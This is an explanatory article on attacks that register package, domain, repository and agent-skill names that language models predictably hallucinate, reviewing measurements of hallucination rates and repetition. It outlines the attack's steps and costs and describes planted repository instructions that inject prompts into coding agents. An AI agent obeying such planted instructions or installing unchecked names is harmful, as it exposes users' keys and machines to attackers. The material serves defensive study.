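# Planting malicious resources at names and addresses that AI models predictably suggest

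## What is the attack, and what does it depend on?

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often respond to requests by naming something to fetch, like a software package, a web address, a code repository or an add-on for an AI agent. Some of those names are wrong, and the same wrong names tend to recur. An attacker who works out a likely wrong name can register it first, put malicious content there and wait for people to follow the model's advice. The attacker does not break into any system or contact the victim. Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, described the whole method for software packages, and researchers have since extended it to web domains, repositories and agent add-ons.

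In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding assistant for a Python script to pull tables out of PDF invoices. The answer contains sensible code and a command to install a library called example-invoice-reader. No such library existed when the model was trained. But two months before the developer's request, a stranger asked the same model similar questions a few hundred times, noticed that this name kept coming back, and uploaded a package under it to the public repository from which Python programmers install code. When the developer runs the command, the installer downloads the stranger's package and runs its setup code with the developer's permissions. That code sends the access keys on the laptop to the stranger's server. The package also contains a working PDF reader, so the script does its job and the developer notices nothing.

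Without the stranger, the same command would have stopped with an error message, and the developer would have lost a minute.

### Where the wrong name comes from

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it uses patterns in its training text to compute how likely each possible next token is, then adds one of the likely ones to the answer. It produces package names the same way. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms, stresses that the model does not look packages up while it writes. For a famous library, the most likely name is the right one because the training text contains it many times. For a new or obscure library, or a job that no library does, the most likely name may only look right.

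A hallucination is a model's confident statement of something false. Here the false thing is a resource identifier, the exact string that software uses to fetch something. The resource may not exist at all, like the invoice library, or it may exist under a different name or owner. Lanyado adds the case of a package that existed when the training data was gathered but has since disappeared. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports that invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0% of all package mentions in the answers of five recent models.

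Many assistants are now agents, meaning language models that can use tools to search the web, run commands and download files themselves. An agent can look up a name before using it, but it may not do so.

### Who gets to own a name

The attack works because the places that assign identifiers mostly give them to whoever asks first.

PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript are public package registries, from which a single command installs a library by name. Anyone with an email address can open an account on either, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a developer who has long run a project elsewhere cannot demand its name from a stranger who used it first on PyPI, even if the developer's project is better known. However, PyPI's maintainers remove malware and empty packages that only hold a name, and they block some names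 in advance for security reasons.

Anyone can buy a web domain. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes registration under the common domain endings as cheap and nearly instantaneous. A new domain also has no history, so filters that block addresses based on past reports have no basis for blocking it.

Code repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, have names of the form owner/repository, where the owner is an account name. People forget who publishes a project, so they ask an assistant to fetch it by its short name and leave the assistant to fill in the owner. If the assistant fills in an owner that does not exist, an attacker can open an account under that name and create the repository there.

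Skills are the newest kind of resource. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, and agents get them from open marketplaces. Publishing a skill is easy. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Skills That Don't Exist* that the marketplace ClawHub accepts accounts a week old, while another, SkillsMP, indexes public repositories and lists more than 1.7 million skills. Each skill on ClawHub has a display name for humans and a separate identifier for software, and the two can differ widely. A user who copies the display name correctly from the catalogue may therefore still give the agent a string that matches no skill's identifier.

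### Why fetching can be enough

pip's *Secure installs* guide warns that installing a package with pip, the standard Python installer, by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Some packages arrive as source code that still needs building, and pip's *Build System Interface* documentation describes how pip passes that work to a build program specified by the package. Whoever wrote the package can therefore run code on the machine before anyone uses the library. Other packages arrive ready-built, as archives called wheels, which the installer only unpacks, but their code can still run later. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that a package's code runs when a program imports it, and that a wheel can include a small file that runs every time Python starts. In March 2026, attackers used such a file in a tampered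 release of litellm, a real and popular library, to steal cloud credentials.

npm long ran scripts included in JavaScript packages automatically during installation. That changed this summer with npm version 12, which no longer runs such scripts from dependencies unless the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Older versions still run them automatically, and in any version the package's ordinary code runs once the developer's program loads it.

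An attack through a web page requires more from the victim, who has to type in a password or point an application at the address. An attack on an agent requires less, because the model reads fetched text and the user's request through the same channel and may obey an instruction in a downloaded file as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can run commands, a paragraph of plain English in a project's introductory file can do the same harm as a malicious program.

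| Resource | Who assigns the identifier | What a victim can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | PyPI or npm, to the first uploader | Keys, files and passwords within reach of the developer's account |
| Web domain | A domain registrar, to the first buyer | Login details, data that an application sends, secrets from automated build systems |
| Code repository | GitHub, to the holder of the owner's account name | Keys stored on disk, the contents of the conversation, control of the machine |
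| Skill | A marketplace such as ClawHub, to the first publisher | Anything the agent can reach, often including files and the command line |

### Five steps and four conditions

Churilov divides the attack into six stages, Unit 42 into four phases, and Yuan and colleagues into three steps, but all three schemes cover the same five events.

1. Predict. The attacker asks a model ordinary questions, many times over, and notes which wrong identifiers recur. Churilov estimates about $1,160 in model fees for a sweep on the scale of his own study, which collected some 200,000 answers.
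2. Register. The attacker takes one of those identifiers and puts malicious content there. The result is a planted resource.
3. Wait. There is no email to send and no advertisement to buy.
4. Suggestion. A user with a similar request gets the same identifier from a model, not necessarily the model that the attacker questioned.
5. Retrieval. The user, or an agent on the user's behalf, fetches the planted resource, and its contents take effect.

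The attack depends on four conditions. The model's output must be predictable, the identifier must be unclaimed or at least open to capture, someone must act on the answer without checking it, and the fetched content must be able to do harm. Model makers can do the most to make output less predictable, registries to protect identifiers from capture, users and agent builders to ensure answers are checked, and the makers of installers and operating environments to limit the harm fetched content can do.

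The attack fails when the model gives the correct address. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to download well-known GitHub projects. For five projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models got the path wrong in 0.9% of answers on average. For ten that appeared in 2025 and were trending at the time of the test, they got it wrong in 92.4%. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which included the old projects but mostly not the new ones. Searching the web also makes models much more accurate. When the coding assistant Cursor CLI searched first, 93.4% of the paths it produced were correct, compared with 0.9% when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of cases, though, which gives an attacker an opening. The attack also works poorly when a model's wrong answers vary too much. For some pairs of model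 and project, they were spread over dozens of paths, as many as 91, so an attacker who held only one of them would catch few downloads.

An attacker can't use an identifier that they can't claim, however often models suggest it. Churilov found 16 npm names that all five of his models invented, but four of them use a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, and only that organisation can publish under it. He had earlier sent PyPI's security team a list of more than a hundred invented Python names. The team replied that 41 of them were open to registration, after accounting for its blocked names and its rule that treats spelling variants as one name. On GitHub, Spira and colleagues found that between 34 and 64% of the paths their models produced for recent projects named a real but unrelated owner, and an outsider cannot create a repository in someone else's account. The user may still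 end up with the wrong code, but not the attacker's. If a skill's marketplace identifier is already taken, an attacker can still capture the request by publishing a rival skill whose description ranks higher when the agent searches the marketplace.

The most natural check is whether the install works, but an invented name that fails to install will succeed once the attacker registers it. Nesbitt remarks that developers rarely verify a package name beyond seeing whether it installs. Lanyado advised checking the creation date, the number of downloads and the comments, since a package that appeared last month ought to have little history. A careful person who does this will often be safe, though a patient attacker can make a package look established. When an agent installs the package, there may be no person to make these checks. Yuan and colleagues point out that many agents approve installations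 automatically, and that when a prompt does appear, it often shows only the name.

Finally, the planted content has to work. Downloading a repository only copies files, and the harm starts when something reads or runs them. In one of the trials by Spira and colleagues, Cursor CLI fetched the researchers' planted repository in 17 of 20 attempts, but the instructions inside worked in only 6 of those 17, for an overall success rate of 30%. Because the rates for each condition multiply, a defence that halves one of them also halves the number of victims. Even a low rate of invented names can still produce many victims if the number of requests is very large.

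### Where the idea and the words came from

In June 2023 Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, published a warning about the technique, which he called "AI package hallucination". He had collected common "how to" questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, put them to ChatGPT through its programming interface, and checked whether the packages in the suggested install commands existed. To demonstrate the attack, he got the name of an unpublished package from ChatGPT and published a harmless package under it. He then played the victim by asking a similar question, getting the same name and installing the package. In a March 2024 follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado recalled that almost 30% of his 2023 questions had drawn at least one invented package.

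Registering package names that language models invent is now called "slopsquatting". The word came in April 2025 from a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation. By Nesbitt's account, they were discussing registries' logs of failed requests. Such logs would show which non-existent packages people try to install, and so which invented names an attacker would most want. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson combined "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of a known name. Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, credited Larson on April 8, and four days later Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's post, which called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting".

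Two more terms followed in the summer of 2026. Unit 42 popularised "phantom squatting" for the abuse of phantom domains, which are unregistered web domains that a model presents as belonging to a real organisation. In July, Spira and colleagues introduced "HalluSquatting", short for hallucination squatting, for registering repository or skill names that models wrongly recall and placing instructions there for the agent that fetches them. They distinguish this from slopsquatting, the earlier package attack, which puts bad code into the software a developer is building. HalluSquatting makes the assistant act against its user while it works.

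## How often do coding models name packages that do not exist?

The best current figure for large models comes from the corrected version of Churilov's study, published in November 2026, which found that 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Small models that run on a developer's own computer invent names much more often. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* and found that 16 to 48% of the names they gave were invented.

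Researchers all measure this by asking a model many programming questions, extracting the package names from its answers and looking each one up in a registry such as PyPI or npm. The details of this procedure affect the results. Churilov's figures fell by about a fifth when he redid the lookup on the same answers.

### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often coding models name packages that do not exist. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 models that were free to download. Most of those 13 had between 1 and 34 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

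The team took half of the questions from Stack Overflow, choosing the most upvoted ones under 240 topic tags. For the other half, they had a language model turn the official descriptions of thousands of popular packages into coding requests. Fourteen models answered 19,200 questions in Python and 19,200 in JavaScript, and two models specialized for Python answered only the Python questions, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

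Finding the package names was difficult because a program's code does not specify which packages it needs, and only 7% of the answers included an install command. So for every sample, the researchers also asked the same model which packages the code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. They compared all the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024.

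The models gave 2.23 million names, of which 440,445 did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B, a small model from Meta, did worst, with 26.12% and 35.71%. In Python, all 16 models invented more names when a question concerned something popular in the previous year.

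### What the 19.7% counts

The most quoted number on this subject, 19.7%, is the share of package names that were invented (440,445 of 2.23 million). People often misreport it as the share of code samples that contain an invented package.

The difference is large because each sample led to almost four names on average, most of them in reply to the follow-up questions. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python names came from install commands it wrote unprompted. Spracklen and colleagues do not report how many samples contained an invented name, and readers can't calculate it from the totals because some samples may contain several invented names and others none.

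The 19.7% figure is pooled across models, and it is close to the average for the open models because they supplied about 1.85 million of the names. Rates for individual models varied widely, from 4 to 5% for GPT-4 at the time to 26 to 36% for CodeLlama 7B.

### Five models in 2026

Between April 22 and 28, 2026, Churilov put the same 39,969 questions once to each of five newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V3.2. Five of Sonnet's answers are missing, so the total is 199,840. He took the package names from install commands and from import statements, the lines that load a library into a program, without asking follow-up questions. His figures therefore describe what a user would see in a single answer.

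The table gives each model's mention rate (the share of all package names in its answers that refer to nonexistent packages) and the share of its answers that contain at least one such name.

| Model | Mention rate | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers affected | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
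| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

These rates are close to those of the 2024 commercial models. Churilov compares his lowest figure, 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the older figure covers only Python. All five models named nonexistent packages more often than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and less often in JavaScript, where its rate was 4.00%. The researchers also collected the names in different ways, so small differences between the two years mean little.

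The earlier large gap between commercial and open models did not appear for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight (publicly downloadable) model in the test. Its mention rate did not differ significantly from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. One model is weak evidence about open models in general, and openness may not have caused the earlier gap, since the open models of 2024 were mostly small and DeepSeek V3.2 is very large.

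Some open models also did well before 2026. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, ten of them open-weight, and the best was an open one, NVIDIA's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B. It invented a package in response to 1.76% of prompts, compared with 5.42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 22.78% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the model NVIDIA had started from. The later stages of training can apparently make a large difference even when a model's size stays the same.

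The kind of question matters too. In Churilov's test, mention rates were 4.8 to 5.4% for requests that a language model had written from package descriptions, and 2.3 to 3.1% for Stack Overflow questions. In both ranges, the higher figure is for questions about what was popular in 2023. That was no longer recent for models of 2026, so newness alone can't explain the difference. These libraries may have less written about them.

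The rates in real use could be higher or lower than these. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on some of them, which would make the measured rates too low. But the test did not include agents that look a package up before naming it, and those agents may name nonexistent packages less often.

### From 1,394 invented names to 1,098

Churilov's study first appeared in May 2026 with higher rates, from 4.62 to 6.10%, and those figures spread widely. 張 (2026) still repeated them in October in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese news article on "phantom dependencies". In November, Churilov checked the suspect names against the live registries and published a fourth version that replaces all the earlier numbers. He used the same model answers but changed which names he counted as false.

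For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell as follows.

| Reason for the correction | Mentions removed | Mentions left |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the earlier versions | | 1,394 |
| Import name of a real package | 189 | 1,205 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 | 1,154 |
| Not a valid package name | 44 | 1,110 |
| Status unclear | 11 | 1,099 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 | 1,098 |

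Haiku's answers contained about 30,200 package names in all, so its mention rate dropped from 4.62 to 3.63%.

Most of the correction concerns Python, where the name used to install a library can differ from the name used to load it. For example, programmers install the image-processing library scikit-image under that name but load it with `import skimage`. A model that writes this line is correct, but a checker that looks for a package with the imported name may find none and wrongly record the name as invented.

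Churilov now checks such names against a public table that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. The table lacks rarer pairs, so he probably still counts some correct code as an error. He skips this step for any name that also appeared in an install command, because the installer would fetch whatever package has that exact name. Even a correct import line carries some risk, because a developer who lacks the library may assume that the package has the same name and try to install that.

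The 51 mentions of existing packages looked like inventions because the earlier versions relied on lists of package names that were older than the test and so lacked anything published in between. A live check can make the opposite mistake, because someone may have registered an invented name since the model gave it, as happened with 25 names. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. He also looked up every name by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all the lookups agreed.

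The 44 invalid names broke the registries' naming rules, for instance by containing a space, so nobody could register them.

Churilov's software also misses some invented package names, because it reads only the first package in a pip command and skips the commands of other installers such as uv, poetry and yarn.

Djire and colleagues describe another way to overcount nonexistent packages. Python comes with built-in modules, such as os and json, that need no installation and are not listed on PyPI. A checker that uses only PyPI's list will wrongly count these modules as made up. When the researchers added the built-in modules to their list of real names, the pooled Python hallucination rate for their eight models fell from 32.3% to 24.7%.

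They argue that earlier studies made this mistake, which would mean the 2024 figures are too high. Churilov's experience suggests otherwise. Programs import built-in modules all the time, yet he found none among his suspect names, even though he had first checked them against the lists that Spracklen and colleagues released. This evidence is indirect, because his software may have handled the modules differently. The 2024 figures are also biased downward, because any invented name that an attacker had registered by January 2024 counted as real.

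### Why the choice of denominator changes the ranking

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention rate of the five models in 2026 but the smallest share of affected answers, because nearly a third of its replies contained no usable code. In those cases the model either declined or returned nothing, and Churilov calls both refusals. A reply without code cannot include a nonexistent package, so refusals lower the share of affected answers, but they are not counted in the mention rate.

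Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4-mini invented at least one package in 3.1% of its answers, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since the questions GPT-5.4-mini answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

Long lists of packages also distort the figures. Suppose a model answers one question with ten names, eight of them false, and another with two real names. Two thirds of its names are false, but the average rate per question is 40%. Djire and colleagues saw this effect when they asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, for packages in the programming language Rust. Of the names it gave, 63.1% did not exist, but the average rate per question was 39.8%.

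Krishna and colleagues used another measure, the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. They combined seven ways of asking with 13 programming tasks and gave each combination to every model five times in each of three languages, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The lowest result for any model and language was 0.22%, or one prompt in 455, and the highest was 46.15%. Prompts that asked for software that does not exist led to invented packages at nearly twice the rate of ordinary prompts.

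The share of answers that contain a false package name is not comparable with the share of all package names that are false. If a model names four packages per answer and each has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, then about 19% of its answers (1 − 0.95⁴) contain at least one false name, even though only 5% of the names are false.

Krishna and colleagues also define invented packages more broadly. They include packages first registered after the model's training data ended, on the grounds that the model cannot have learned of them. This definition covers names that attackers have already registered, but also real new libraries whose names the model happened to guess.

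### Python or JavaScript

Churilov found that the share of package mentions naming nonexistent packages was higher for Python than for JavaScript in every model, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues found the reverse in 2024, with averages of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's, which are more varied.

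Differences in how the studies collected package names may explain part of the reversal. Krishna and colleagues, who also took names from import statements, found Python worse too, with an average of 23.14% of prompts against 14.73% for JavaScript. Djire and colleagues asked models to list packages, much as the 2024 team had, and their counts show a slightly higher rate for JavaScript overall, 28% against 25%, though not for every model. Reading import statements puts Python at a disadvantage because some of its packages have import names that differ from their package names, and Churilov's table corrects only for the common ones. Running both methods on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

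Registry size may also matter. In January 2025 npm held about 3.4 million packages and PyPI about 600,000, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match an existing package. Krishna and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for JavaScript's lower rate. All these measurements test only whether a package exists, so a name that happens to belong to an unrelated or malicious package usually counts as correct.

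### Models that run on a developer's own computer

Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the kind of small model that some developers run on their own machines to save money or keep their code private. The researchers gave each model 1,000 requests in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust), repeated everything three times, and checked the package names against registry lists from March 2026. Mistral 7B invented the smallest share of its package names, 16.1%, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented the largest, 47.9%.

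Within each family of models, larger versions invented a clearly smaller share of package names. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 invented 38.2% of its names, and the 4-billion-parameter version invented 18.4%. The rate fell by 18 percentage points in the DeepSeek family and 20 in the Qwen family. Krishna and colleagues also found that larger models tend to invent fewer packages, with a correlation of −0.59 between the rate and the logarithm of the model's size. But Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate than the 70B version in their test, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Churilov's.

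Raj and Sahu report in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) that 21.7% of the package names from two local models were hallucinations. This equals the 2024 average for open models, but the two figures measure different things. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 Python requests, about a third of which were meant to provoke invented names, gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, and passed its failures on to Llama 3.3 70B. Their software flagged 179 of the 823 names in the answers.

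About half of the flagged names exist on PyPI. The software flagged them because their registry entries looked suspicious, for example by listing no maintainer. The paper describes them as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, but 54 of these 90 flags were for the import names of real libraries, such as pil for Pillow and skimage for scikit-image. A model that wrote those names in an import statement was probably right. Only 89 of the 823 names, or 10.8%, were missing from PyPI.

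In the same study, the measured failure rate depended heavily on the software that picked out the package names. The first version treated ordinary words in the models' explanations, such as "github", as packages, and the smaller model failed on 79% of requests. A later version fixed this and added a table of import names, and the model then failed on about 30%, although the two sets of requests only partly overlapped. The type of request mattered just as much. In the final test, the model failed on none of the routine data-engineering tasks and on 73.3% of the requests in the hardest adversarial group.

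### Models released since April 2026

None of these studies set out to test a model released since April 2026. Djire and colleagues published in the second half of the year, as did Raj and Sahu, but both teams measured older models. In the November version of his study, Churilov rechecked the answers he had collected in April.

DeepSeek may be an accidental exception. Churilov reached its model through a general name, deepseek-chat, which the company can point at a new version at any time. Data returned during the same period carried the label deepseek-v4-flash, so some of the answers he attributes to V3.2 may have come from its successor.

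Later models could have lower rates, especially where an assistant checks the registry before it answers. But commercial models made little measurable progress in avoiding invented package names between GPT-4 Turbo and the spring of 2026, even though they became far better at programming.

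## Why can an outsider predict which names a model will invent?

An invented name is often the model's most probable answer to a question, so different people who ask that question tend to get the same name.

### From scores to names

To choose the next token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random in proportion to them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then the formula, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives it, is

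pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum at the bottom is the same for every token, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T).

Suppose a model can fill a spot in its answer with one of three package names, and treat each name as a single token, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The top name's probability is 7.39/11.11, or 67%. The same calculation at other temperatures gives these probabilities.

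| Temperature | Name with score 2 | Name with score 1 | Name with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | close to 0 |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the ranking of the names never changes. If the name with the score of 2 does not exist, lowering the temperature only makes the model repeat the mistake more consistently. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

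Most package names consist of several tokens, and the probability of the whole name is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. If a name has four tokens and each is 95% likely, the model generates the whole name 81% of the time.

Models still often invent names under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so unlucky draws don't seem to be the main cause. When Djire and colleagues tried it on their eight small models, the share of invented Python names fell only from 24.7% to 19.3%. Spracklen and colleagues tried other settings that stop a model from drawing improbable tokens, and the rate rose by 1.16% on average. They note that other hallucinations, unlike invented package names, generally occur when the model draws an improbable token.

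Models do invent more names at high temperatures. In the same study, the rates of invented names for OpenAI's models rose only slightly between T = 0 and T = 1, then climbed to 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at T = 2. The open models could be set as high as T = 5, where they named more nonexistent packages than real ones. But names that appear only at such settings are unlikely at normal ones, so an attacker has little use for them.

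An outsider can estimate how likely a commercial model is to invent a given name well enough by questioning it repeatedly, even though the model's internal scores are hidden. A name with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 answers.

### Ten repeats of the same question

To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 random questions that had produced an invented package name in their main test and asked the model each one ten more times. This part of the study covered Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared all ten times, 39% never reappeared, and 15% reappeared between two and nine times, which leaves about 3% that reappeared once.

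To see what this implies, suppose that a name has the same chance of appearing in every answer and that the answers are independent.

| Chance per answer | Appears in all ten | Appears in none of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | close to 0 | 90% |
| 10% | close to 0 | 35% |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | close to 0 |
| 95% | 60% | close to 0 |
| 99% | 90% | close to 0 |

A name with a 30% chance of appearing in each answer would appear in all ten answers only about six times in a million. Even a name with a 90% chance would do so only about a third of the time. Moderately likely names could not account for the 43% that came back every time, so most of those names must have had probabilities near one. Most of the names that never came back had probabilities below about 10%.

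The test began with names that a model had already invented once, so it favored names the model was more likely to produce. Its figures therefore describe the names an attacker would collect in a first pass through the questions. The full set of names a model could invent would include many more rare ones.

Temperature may explain part of the result. In the main test, the researchers used T = 0.7 when models wrote code and T = 0.01 when they asked the models which packages they needed. The paper gives no separate settings for the repetition test. At T = 0.01, a model gives practically the same answer to the same question every time. In the toy example, the top name would appear all ten times in nearly every trial at T = 0.1, but in only 1.7% of trials at T = 1.

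The same settings could also explain why so few names fell between the extremes. The model would answer the follow-up question about the original task nearly the same way each time, but its answer to the question about its code could change whenever the code did. If the repetition test used these settings, users of ordinary chat assistants would see less repetition than the test's 43%, because those assistants usually run at higher temperatures.

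Newer results for agent skills show that models differ greatly in how often they repeat a false name. Yuan and colleagues put 500 questions to seven models and agents, ten times each, and counted how often the most frequent false skill name appeared for each question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it appeared 7.8 times in ten on average, and in 53% of cases it appeared all ten times. With the open-weight models, it appeared 1.5 to 2.0 times. The researchers picked the most frequent name from the same ten answers, so the count could not fall below one, and 1.5 is close to no repetition. An attacker who saw a single answer from Sonnet would therefore learn a good deal about the next one, but would learn little this way about the open-weight models.

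Lanyado got lower figures in 2024 when he asked four models 20 questions 100 times each. He reported "repetitiveness" of 13.6% for GPT-3.5, 14% for Google's Gemini Pro, 19.6% for GPT-4 and 24.2% for Cohere's Coral. He did not define the term, so these figures are not properly comparable with the 43%. If they are the share of answers that contained the same invented name, even the lowest would be about one answer in seven.

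All three tests repeated identical questions, whereas victims phrase their requests in their own words. In Churilov's data, some names recur across different questions. He put each question to each model only once, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 produced its 605 distinct invented names 1,098 times, so most of the repeats must have come from different questions.

### Why models from different makers invent the same names

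An attacker gains more from a name that several models suggest, because a single registration reaches users of all those models. Churilov proposes two reasons why different models suggest the same names.

The first reason is that AI companies train their models on much of the same public web text, including tutorials and forum posts that refer to a package by an informal name. For example, the AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, which Python users install as an optional part of another package by adding [cli] to that package's name. A model that has seen the tool's name many times can easily write "pip install huggingface-cli" instead. Lanyado found this mistake so often that he registered a harmless package under that name.

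The second reason is that models extend naming conventions too far. Programs written with the web framework Ember load parts of it under names such as @ember/service, which look exactly like npm package names. But Ember ships these parts inside its main package, and npm has no separate package called @ember/service. All five of Churilov's models invented the same four names of this kind.

Conventions also mislead when the real name is irregular. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT gave the wrong name for a library for the database ArangoDB. The official Node.js library is called arangojs, and a model has no rule for deriving that ending.

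Many invented names blend two real ones. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loaded @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger, a package that does not exist. In the same answer, it correctly loaded @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http, a real package from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. The false name fits Jaeger, a real tracing tool, into the real package's naming pattern.

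Some invented names come unchanged from another package registry. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the Python names their models invented were real JavaScript packages, and Yuan and colleagues found that 15% of false skill names matched a real package on PyPI or npm. Deleted packages account for very few invented names. Spracklen and colleagues listed 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI, and only 133 of them were among the 76,489 invented names.

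Language models also share mistakes on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. If package names follow this pattern, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. That is uncertain, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a package name can be wrong in countless ways.

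### How far the inventions overlap

In the corrected version of his study, Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half differ by one character from the name of a registered package.

He also compared the models in pairs by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest value, 0.342, with 344 names in common out of 1,005. The mean over all ten pairs was 0.219. If two lists of equal length had that similarity, about 36% of the names on each would also be on the other.

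Models from the same company did not invent more similar names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity score of 0.176, near the bottom of the range, while the highest-scoring pair came from a Chinese company and an American one. Churilov could not tell whether that pair shared training data or had separately developed similar naming patterns.

The 2024 study seems to show the opposite. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of distinct invented names were each produced by only one of their 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same families. They concluded that each model generally invents its own names.

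Much of the disagreement comes from counting distinct names, which gives a name that appears once the same weight as one that appears fifty times. Churilov's 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in his data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Shared names appeared about 26 times each on average, and the others 1.7 times. So a large part of the invented names users see can be common to several models even when most distinct names come from only one.

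The same pattern is weaker for false skill names. Yuan and colleagues found that 92.8% of these names each came from only one model or agent. The remaining 7.2%, which came from more than one, made up 15.3% of all false recommendations.

The small open models in the 2024 study probably also added many rare names to the count. Large commercial models were already inventing some of the same names at the time, and Lanyado found 215 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Coral all produced.

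Churilov's count of 104 is probably too low because he took only one answer per question from each model. If a name has a 50% chance of appearing in each model's answer to a question, all five models will give it only about 3% of the time. Asking each question repeatedly would reveal more shared names.

### What one planted name is worth

The number of victims that an attacker can expect from one name is a product of three factors:

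expected installs = requests × probability of the name × share acted on unchecked

Requests are the questions asked over some period to which the name is a possible answer. The probability is the chance that an answer contains the name, averaged over the models and wordings people use. The last factor is the share of those answers that a person or an agent acts on without finding out whether the package is what it should be. The formula counts installs, not money, and applies only to a name the attacker can register.

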